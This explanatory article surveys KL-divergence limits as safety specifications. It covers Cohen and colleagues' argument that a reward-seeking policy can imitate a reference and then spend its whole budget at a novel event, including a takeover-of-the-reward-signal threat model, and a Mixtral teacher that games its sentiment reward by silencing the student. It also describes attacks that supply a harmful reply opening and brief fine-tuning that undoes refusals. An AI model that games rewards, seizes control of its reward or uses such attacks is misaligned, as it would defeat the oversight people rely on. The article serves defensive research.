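The density ratio P*/Q is therefore at most 2^Δ, which limits D(P*‖Q) to Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. The printed theorem allows roughly twice as much, but its proof gives this figure. The limit covers the rest of the system's life, however long, and doesn't involve the humans' own conduct.

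Most of the additions take little code, including the search, the bookkeeping and a reward that simply adds up points. The search also needs a target, which is the intended reward multiplied by the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. Writing that product exactly could take many bits, but it can be rounded. For a history with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), about 27 bits and a little overhead are enough to set the target within 1% of the maximum.

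If the additions come to 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, switching to the reward-seeking policy adds at most 693 nats of divergence. This is far more than anyone would allow for one reply. But if the limit is 0.001 nats per token and applies to the running total, it reaches 693 nats after 693,000 tokens. The system can imitate the reference with no divergence until a suitable event occurs and then use the full 693 nats at once, because by the chain rule the total is the sum of the per-token divergences, however they are distributed.

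The theorem shows that such a policy can satisfy the KL constraint. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues argue from earlier work on reward-seeking agents. They consider a system that can permanently secure the highest reward only by taking control of the reward signal away from people, and that is capable enough to find this strategy. Someone who rejects their argument can still accept the theorem. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would not help, because that measure fails even when the imitation is perfect.

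### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data affects the limit only through the event E. A longer history contains more kinds of event, so the simplest one that hasn't happened yet takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing to happen to a person in the past month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life.

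They prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "T time steps have passed", which is new at time T by definition and takes about as many bits to describe as T itself. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions. 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ takes a few characters to write, whereas a typical number with 30 digits takes 30. So however much time has passed, a simple new event is still to come, and the safe budget barely rises as the data grow.

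The event may be very far in the future, though, and a system that runs for a week can't use an event a billion years off. The proposition is therefore more worrying for long-lived agents than for a chatbot that starts afresh with each conversation. But short-lived systems also meet new situations. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

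### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the researchers tested the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from Mistral. They used a version trained only to predict text, which served as the reference and also played a student in a written conversation. The system being trained played the teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which a small classifier scored from 0 to 1. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

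An ordinary penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this also stopped the teacher from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a hard limit on the divergence into the network. At each token, the network outputs the share of the episode's remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the network's own distribution with the reference's until the divergence equals that amount. They trained three teachers with 20 nats per episode and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

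The teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty replies are so short that many fit into one episode. The first few silences add a lot of KL divergence because Mixtral gives them low probability. After that, Mixtral predicts more silence, so continuing adds almost none. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more rewards. A limit of 10 nats was too low for that switch, and the teacher silenced the conversation only some of the time.

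The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. Each cell gives the share of comparisons each teacher won, in the same order as the column heading, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Question | 20 nats vs. untrained | 10 nats vs. untrained | 20 nats vs. 10 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% / 88.7% | 15.3% / 84.7% | 17.7% / 82.3% |
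| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% / 96.0% | 29.0% / 71.0% | 14.3% / 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues argue that the teacher had moved further from people than from Mixtral. If a system always does something that people do once in 22,000 conversations, it is at least 10 nats from them, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The researchers don't find it plausible that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data would answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. The teacher was therefore probably more than 10 nats from the people whom Mixtral imitates, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

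The human frequency here is a guess, since nobody has measured it. The calculation also assumes a teacher that goes silent in every episode. If the teacher goes silent in 90% of episodes, the two-outcome formula requires the human frequency to be below about 1 in 96,000, and if it goes silent in half of them, below 1 in 2 billion. The 10-nat teachers' silence was only partly successful, so the conclusion is less secure for them than the round figure makes it seem.

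The researchers doubled the episodes to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as 10 nats over 256, 0.039 nats per token, but allows a much more complete change of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of the total divergence.

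The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can redirect an imitator to a simple behaviour that people would rarely show, while adding little KL divergence. It doesn't test the claim that high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence would be simple under any reward. The researchers also think their result helps explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, although other explanations fit those measurements too.

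### A pessimistic imitator

The extra term in the formula for D(P‖H) can't be positive if the imitator never overestimates a human probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed an imitator with this property in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and Cohen and colleagues propose it as the reference. The imitator ranks its models of the human by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to choose.

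Suppose three models of the plant's operators are plausible:

| | Check the valve | Reduce the load | Disable the alarm | Ask a human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 60% | 37% | 3% | |
| Model 3 | 65% | 35% | 0% | |
| Average | 65% | 34% | 1% | |
| Lowest | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the models equally averages their probabilities. It therefore assigns a 1% probability to disabling the alarm, which an optimiser can amplify, while the pessimistic imitator assigns it zero.

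The proof that this works takes two lines. Let Q_min be the pessimistic imitator, and suppose that the true human distribution H is among the plausible models:

Q_min(y) ≤ H(y) for every output y, because a minimum is never above any of its members.

So ln( P(y)/Q_min(y) ) ≥ ln( P(y)/H(y) ) for every y, and averaging over P gives D(P‖Q_min) ≥ D(P‖H).

Any system within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the human. If the human would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and so must any system with a finite budget. The assumption about H holds with probability at least 1 − δ throughout the system's life if α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true model.

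### The cost of asking

A system that always answers can't get arbitrarily close to a reference whose probabilities add up to less than one. In the table they add up to 0.9, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. If the plausible models disagreed completely, every minimum would be zero and every policy would be infinitely far from the reference. The system must therefore be allowed to decline to answer, and someone must be available when it does.

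Even slight disagreement makes it unlikely that a long reply will be completed without asking. If the minimums add up to 0.99 at each token, the chance for a 1,000-token reply is about 0.004%.

The requests become rarer as the imitator learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, has a finite expected value. This still permits infinitely many requests. For example, a probability that falls as one over the square root of the number of steps would satisfy the theorem and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

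In a simulation that illustrates the method, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent's habits, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching the usual pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator needed help with about 4% of the recommendations.

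The proven guarantee is much weaker than this. If all the models start with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example, even though the sum over 32,768 steps can never exceed 32,768. The limit grows with the inverse cube of α, and α has to be smaller than the starting weight of the true model, so the limit becomes very large when there are many models. The authors think better bounds may exist.

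This weakness dominated the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post presenting the work. One commenter described wrong models that each predict the human correctly except at a single moment, when they propose a catastrophe. (The twins in the later theorem behave the same way.) In the worst case, the imitator has to make one request for each such model, so the number of requests grows in inverse proportion to the true model's starting weight. The commenter thought this weight could be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. An author agreed about the worst case but replied that most wrong models make early mistakes, and that a single paragraph of human text would rule out at least half of them.

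Another commenter sketched an algorithm for humans who always act the same way in the same situation. It queries the human roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ times, where ε is the total starting weight of the treacherous models and δ is a lower limit on the weight of the true one. That would be a great improvement if treacherous models are rare. Nobody knows how to estimate ε/δ, though, and the first commenter, who accepted the calculation, gave a significant probability to it being 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

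The proof fails if none of the imitator's models matches the human, which is usually the case with real people, and setting α requires an estimate of the true model's weight. Nobody has found a practical way to approximate the method for language models. Cohen and colleagues mention using several trained networks as the plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same explanation of the data. They also accept that forbidding inhuman behaviour limits how far a system can surpass people, and aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" but not catastrophic.

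### Attempts since 2025

Cohen and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in July 2025. The closest follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), keeps the human mentor but drops the KL limit. Its agent maximises reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent could lose far more than it could gain. Whenever its expected reward drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

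The design makes use of the earlier problem that an open-minded learner can't rule out simple possibilities in a new situation. One such possibility is that the new event leads to a reward of −L from then on. If a program of K bits can recognise the event, this possibility has a weight of at least about 2^(−K), so an L larger than a constant times 2^K is enough to trigger the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will then never cause such an event unless a mentor has already caused one.

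The bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows only with the logarithm of one over the true environment's starting weight, which is far better than the pessimistic imitator's bound. But it is also proportional to L, so guarding against events that take ten more bits to describe multiplies the bound by about 1,000. The agent also hands over control at random to learn from the mentors, though less often over time. It still isn't computable, and it blocks beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor might be unable to stop this.

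The nearest method that anyone can run today is the consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues. In its most cautious setting, which allows one attempt and compares against only the safest model, it returns each output with the lowest probability that any model in the group assigns to it, and otherwise declines to answer. This applies the pessimistic imitator's rule to a handful of existing models, and the two-line proof still holds if one of them is trustworthy. Like the imitator, the method can fail to give an answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in their outputs, and in this setting a single malicious model can force the method to decline every time.

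*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a requirement that a group of models always have some chance of eventually giving a usable answer, even a risky one. This makes the method more useful, but a developer who relies on refusal as the safeguard would lose part of that safeguard.

### References that are too confident

An imitator can also make the opposite error and give far too little probability to reasonable actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this in simulated robots. The references were neural networks that predict a bell curve of movements for each situation. Near the expert's demonstrations, the width of the curve reflected how much the expert's movements varied. Away from them, the width shrank almost to nothing, so the network was most certain where it had no data. Training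 rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and doesn't penalise false certainty elsewhere.

For bell curves with centres μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀, where the zeros mark the reference, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = ln(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the robot's curve has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its centre is 0.1 from the reference's. If the reference's standard deviation is also 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the reference's standard deviation is 0.01, the divergence rises to 97 nats, and at 0.001 it is about 10,000. The gradient grows in the same way, so the penalty overwhelms the reward and pulls the robot towards the reference's movements, even though these are more or less arbitrary.

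Rudner and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing only the variance of a reference whose average movements were fixed and good enough to reach 60% of the best possible performance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the robots learned badly or not at all. At even smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the software to handle.

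The obvious repairs don't work well. A minimum variance stops the explosion but still pulls the robot towards poor movements in unfamiliar situations, and all the learned neural references in the experiments already had such a minimum. Averaging several networks reduced the false certainty without removing it. A Gaussian process did work. This is a statistical model that bases its predictions on similarity to the demonstrations and becomes less certain further from them. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the researchers gave every reference the same average movements and varied only how they calculated its uncertainty. The robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process and at most 20% of the time with the neural alternatives. The added training time was moderate. With 15,000 data points, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

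This repair is awkward for a safety specification because the Gaussian process gives the robot more freedom in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Rudner and colleagues want the robot to explore there, but Cohen and colleagues show that an optimiser can exploit an uncertain imitator in those same situations. Exploration does no damage in a simulated hand, but it could in a chemical plant, where a reference that represents its uncertainty accurately needs to be combined with a rule for handing control to a person.

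## Which inputs the requirement covers when a safe model is trained further

If the reference is a safety-trained language model, the KL requirement has to preserve the model's safe behaviour while later training teaches it something else. This case involves no gap between an imitator and the people it imitates, but later training can weaken the safe behaviour. Latif and colleagues tested successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B Instruct on harmful requests from the AILuminate benchmark. Unsafe answers rose from 4.8% after instruction training to 9.8% two training stages later. On a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench, they rose from 3.0% to 3.9%, which is no more than the difference between two runs of the same version.

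### Averages and worst cases

A specification for a model that accepts any prompt has to combine the divergences on many inputs. Let D_x be the divergence on input x, and w(x) the share of that input in the test. An average limit requires

Σ w(x) × D_x ≤ d

while a worst-case limit requires D_x ≤ d for every x. Since no divergence is negative, an average limit also restricts how many inputs can have a large one: at most a share d/t of them can exceed t. An average of 0.01 nats, for example, allows at most 1% of inputs to exceed 1 nat.

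A low average divergence on test inputs guarantees little about inputs that were rare in the test. If the test average is d, and no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the average in use is at most c × d. Suppose one kind of attack makes up one in 10,000 test inputs, and an attacker sends nothing else. Then c is 10,000, and a test average of 0.01 nats guarantees only that the divergence on the attacker's prompts averages at most 100 nats. If the test included no attacks of that kind, its average sets no limit on the divergence for them.

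Testing can't establish a worst-case limit, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows almost 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Software can enforce such a limit as it generates text, as in the Mixtral experiment described earlier, but this requires extra computation to run the reference model.

A less demanding compromise is to test groups of inputs and report the worst group. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complied with 13.1% of the original requests and an average of 32.8% across the styles, but 91.5% in the worst style. Styles that used ciphers lowered the average, probably because the model couldn't read them. An average divergence over phrasings could also hide a style with a large divergence, although these figures are compliance rates.

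### Close under one prompt, unconstrained under another

Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a safety instruction and a KL penalty of weight 0.04, then tested it without the instruction. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019. The final test used 200 harmful requests with eight replies to each. The starting model gave unsafe replies 15.4% of the time and the trained model 15.3%, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.9 to +1.6 percentage points.

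The logged divergence of 0.0019 nats is an average per token. Replies in training averaged about 750 to 790 tokens, so the divergence per reply comes to as much as 1.5 nats. If the logged figure were per reply, Pinsker's inequality would mean the unsafe rate could change by at most 3.1 percentage points. At 1.5 nats, the rate could rise from 15.4% to 93% even under the tighter two-outcome formula. The conversion is rough because the software sampled tokens with adjusted probabilities but calculated the divergence from unadjusted ones, which biases the estimate.

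Even with an exact per-reply figure, a model could match the reference perfectly whenever the instruction is present, obey every harmful request when it is absent, and still have a measured divergence of zero. Latif and colleagues explain how training could move a model in that direction. For a small change u in the model's weights, the divergence on the training prompts is approximately

½ × uᵀFu

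where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the outputs on those prompts. A direction that affects only plain chat contributes nothing, so the penalty doesn't resist it.

The experiment doesn't demonstrate such a hidden change, because the starting model was already unsafe and the training was supposed to improve it. The unchanged rate means the training failed to make plain chat safer. With the instruction present, the average reward on validation prompts rose from 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150. The model may also have moved further than the logged values indicate. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 93% to 88%, largely because it left more problems without a final answer, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

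A developer can avoid the dependence on prompts by penalising distance from the reference model's weights. Latif and colleagues did this with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and keeps more of those that score well. The unsafe rate in plain chat was 9.9% with the weight penalty and 13.8% without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the same AI judge scored replies in both training and testing. Deriving a limit on unsafe replies from the distance between weights also requires knowing how sensitive the replies are to the weights, which the researchers did not measure.

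Context includes the settings a model runs with. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at four sizes and found that all gave more unsafe answers with their optional reasoning mode on. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% with no change to the weights. Testing closeness with reasoning off therefore doesn't cover a system that runs with it on.

### Training on tasks that have nothing to do with safety

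Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analyse models trained with a KL penalty on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. For one prompt, let s be the chance that a given way of answering is safe, g the chance that it is correct, and w = e^(g/β). Under the best penalised policy, the probability of a safe answer changes by

Cov_Q(s, w) / E_Q[w]

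where Cov_Q is the covariance under the reference. If safety and correctness are independent, the covariance is zero and the safe rate stays the same.

Independence fails when the correct answer is also the dangerous one. Suppose the reference refuses a request for malicious code 99% of the time and writes working code the other 1%. If training rewards working code and β = 0.1, the best policy writes it 99.5% of the time. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for each prompt, the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In this example the bound is 9.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

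The theorem also doesn't cover prompts outside the training set. The training objective doesn't include them, so it doesn't determine how the model responds to them, and training on mathematics can change other answers because they depend on the same weights. The case for this kind of training therefore rests on experiments. Cho and colleagues used five sets of harmful prompts to test Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics or coding, and report that safety stayed the same or improved.

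Divergence on a new task gives some information about behaviour elsewhere. In the digits-and-clothing experiment described earlier, divergence measured on digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, which Lambert calls surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense and coding. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so applying the result to safety is an extrapolation.

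Other measures predicted forgetting less well than the forward KL. In the small network, the forward KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, and total variation distance explained 80%. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, which is a reason to be cautious about using weight distance as a safety measure.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether lower divergence protects old skills by constructing training labels that were fully accurate but as close as possible to the starting network's own answers. Imitating these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but only for the small network. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in language models, where forward KL had a correlation of 0.52 with lost performance and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

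Some divergence on the new task is unavoidable. If the reference solves a problem 30% of the time, any policy that always solves it has a divergence of at least −ln 0.3, or 1.2 nats. A single limit for all inputs would have to allow that much on harmful requests too. A better specification sets a generous limit for the new task and a tight one for a separate set of safety prompts.

### A test with deliberately bad training data

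Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start suggesting self-harm in reply to everyday questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a KL penalty measured only on the narrow data can prevent this.

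They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The penalty, with a weight of 0.1, compared the model with its original version at each token of those answers. An AI judge then scored replies to 24 general questions and to held-out questions from the same field as the training data. The scores on the held-out questions show whether a defence also blocks the narrow behaviour that the data teach. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies.

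| Training data | General: no defence | General: KL penalty | Same field: no defence | Same field: KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% in every field, although it never compared the two models on general questions. It also made the model learn less of what the data taught. That is welcome when the lesson is bad advice, but the penalty can't tell bad lessons from good ones, so Kaczér and colleagues tried it on harmless tasks as well:

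| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra with swapped symbols, three versions | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about algebra with the meanings of the operation symbols swapped. It learned Faroese slightly better with the penalty than without it, so the penalty does not block every new task. Most of the scores come from single runs, and Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would impair learning on realistic tasks.

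The preferred defence mixes 5% ordinary questions with good answers into the training data, chosen because misaligned models predict those answers much worse than the aligned model does. General misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned all the tasks. The extra examples include inputs from outside the narrow task, which a penalty applied only to the task data doesn't cover.

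The penalty also has to stay in place during any later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. A company that trains models for customers on its own servers can apply the penalty every time, but it can't once it has released the weights.

### Tighter limits where the risk is higher

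A penalty that varies with the input could protect safety without blocking harmless learning. Latif and colleagues cite work by Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) that adjusts the strength of the constraint to the estimated safety risk.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the density-ratio cap from the section on training allows a one-in-a-million harm to reach 2.2% of replies at β = 0.1. Such a scheme could raise β to 1 on the risky prompts, which would lower this limit to 2.7 in a million. But if the risk estimator missed 5% of risky prompts, those would keep the looser limit, and the average over all risky prompts could reach 0.11%, almost all of it from the missed prompts.

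### Safety in the first few tokens

The input for each new token includes the text already written, so the choice of inputs also matters within a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 requests. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

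Those tokens are usually the start of a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its replies to the harmful requests. Even the pretrained version mostly behaves safely after such an opening. It gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore score well in safety training by changing little more than how its replies begin.

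An attacker can exploit this by writing the start of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost always refused the harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42% of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

A KL test on the model's own replies is barely affected by how the model continues a harmful answer, because the model rarely starts one. Suppose the reference and the system each start to comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 replies, and their continuations then differ by 5 nats. By the chain rule, this adds only 0.0005 nats to the divergence of a whole reply. But an attacker who supplies the start of the answer gets the full 5-nat difference every time. A specification can cover this case by including prompts with partly written harmful answers among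 its test inputs.

Further training can also undo the refusals quickly. With 100 harmful examples, six updates raised the harmful rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's distribution changed most at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a training loss that protects the opening. It multiplies the usual update at token t by

2 / (1 + (P/Q)^β_t)

Here P/Q is the density ratio for the training token, with the safety-trained model as the reference, and β_t sets the strength of protection at each position. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. When the model being trained gives a token ten times the probability that the reference does, the update shrinks to 48% of its usual size at the first token, 2% at the next four and 89% later in the reply. They also derive this loss from reinforcement learning with a separate KL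 penalty weight at each position.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful replies after training, and the score measures performance on the task.

| Training data | Harmful: ordinary loss | Harmful: protected opening | Score: ordinary loss | Score: protected opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | – | – |
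| Hidden trigger for harmful replies | 90.9 | 10.9 | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The protection lowers performance only slightly on summaries and queries, but by about four points in mathematics, although Gemma showed no loss there. Like the KL penalty against emergent misalignment, it works only if whoever runs the training uses it. It also leaves the model as vulnerable as the reference was when someone else supplies the opening of its response, because a model that stays close to a reference with shallow safety keeps that shallow safety.

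Making the reference model safer later in its replies is a separate task. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary requests and 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The rate of harmful continuations after a supplied opening of 5 to 40 tokens fell below 5%, while the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

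Later work has pursued the same goal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged training method to suppress the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 2.7 times that of standard DPO, and the model resisted supplied answer openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at those markers separates harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at the answer's last token. A KL limit on ordinary outputs doesn't protect that internal signal, so a developer who relies on the signal has to check separately that it survives further training.

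### Monitoring after deployment

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists KL divergence as a way to detect when the data a system receives in deployment have drifted from its training data. This compares inputs, but a developer can also compare the system's current outputs with those of a validated baseline, for example by sorting replies into categories and calculating the divergence between the two sets of category frequencies.

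Comparing outputs alone can miss a serious failure. Suppose that at validation 2% of requests were harmful and the system refused 99% of them. Later, 4% are harmful and it refuses only 49.5%. If it never refuses harmless requests, refusals make up 1.98% of all replies in both periods, so the divergence between the overall refusal rates is zero. Among harmful requests, the divergence is 1.6 nats. A monitor should therefore compare replies separately for each kind of request, or send the system the same prompts at regular intervals. Fixed prompts rule out changes in the users as an explanation, but they can't reveal problems with other requests.

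Small divergences may also be noise. With 20 categories and 1,000 replies, the measured divergence averages about 0.01 nats even if nothing has changed and the baseline frequencies are known exactly. Latif and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tested the same saved models twice with matching settings and one reply to each of 200 prompts. The KL-trained model's unsafe rate was 3 points above the starting model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other, so they used eight replies per prompt in their main test.

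The classifier that sorts the replies has to stay fixed too. Latif and colleagues found that three AI judges marked about 23%, 16% and 11% of the same replies as unsafe. If a developer used the most lenient judge for the baseline and later switched to the strictest, identical replies would appear to have drifted by 0.06 nats. Switching the other way could hide a real increase in unsafe replies.
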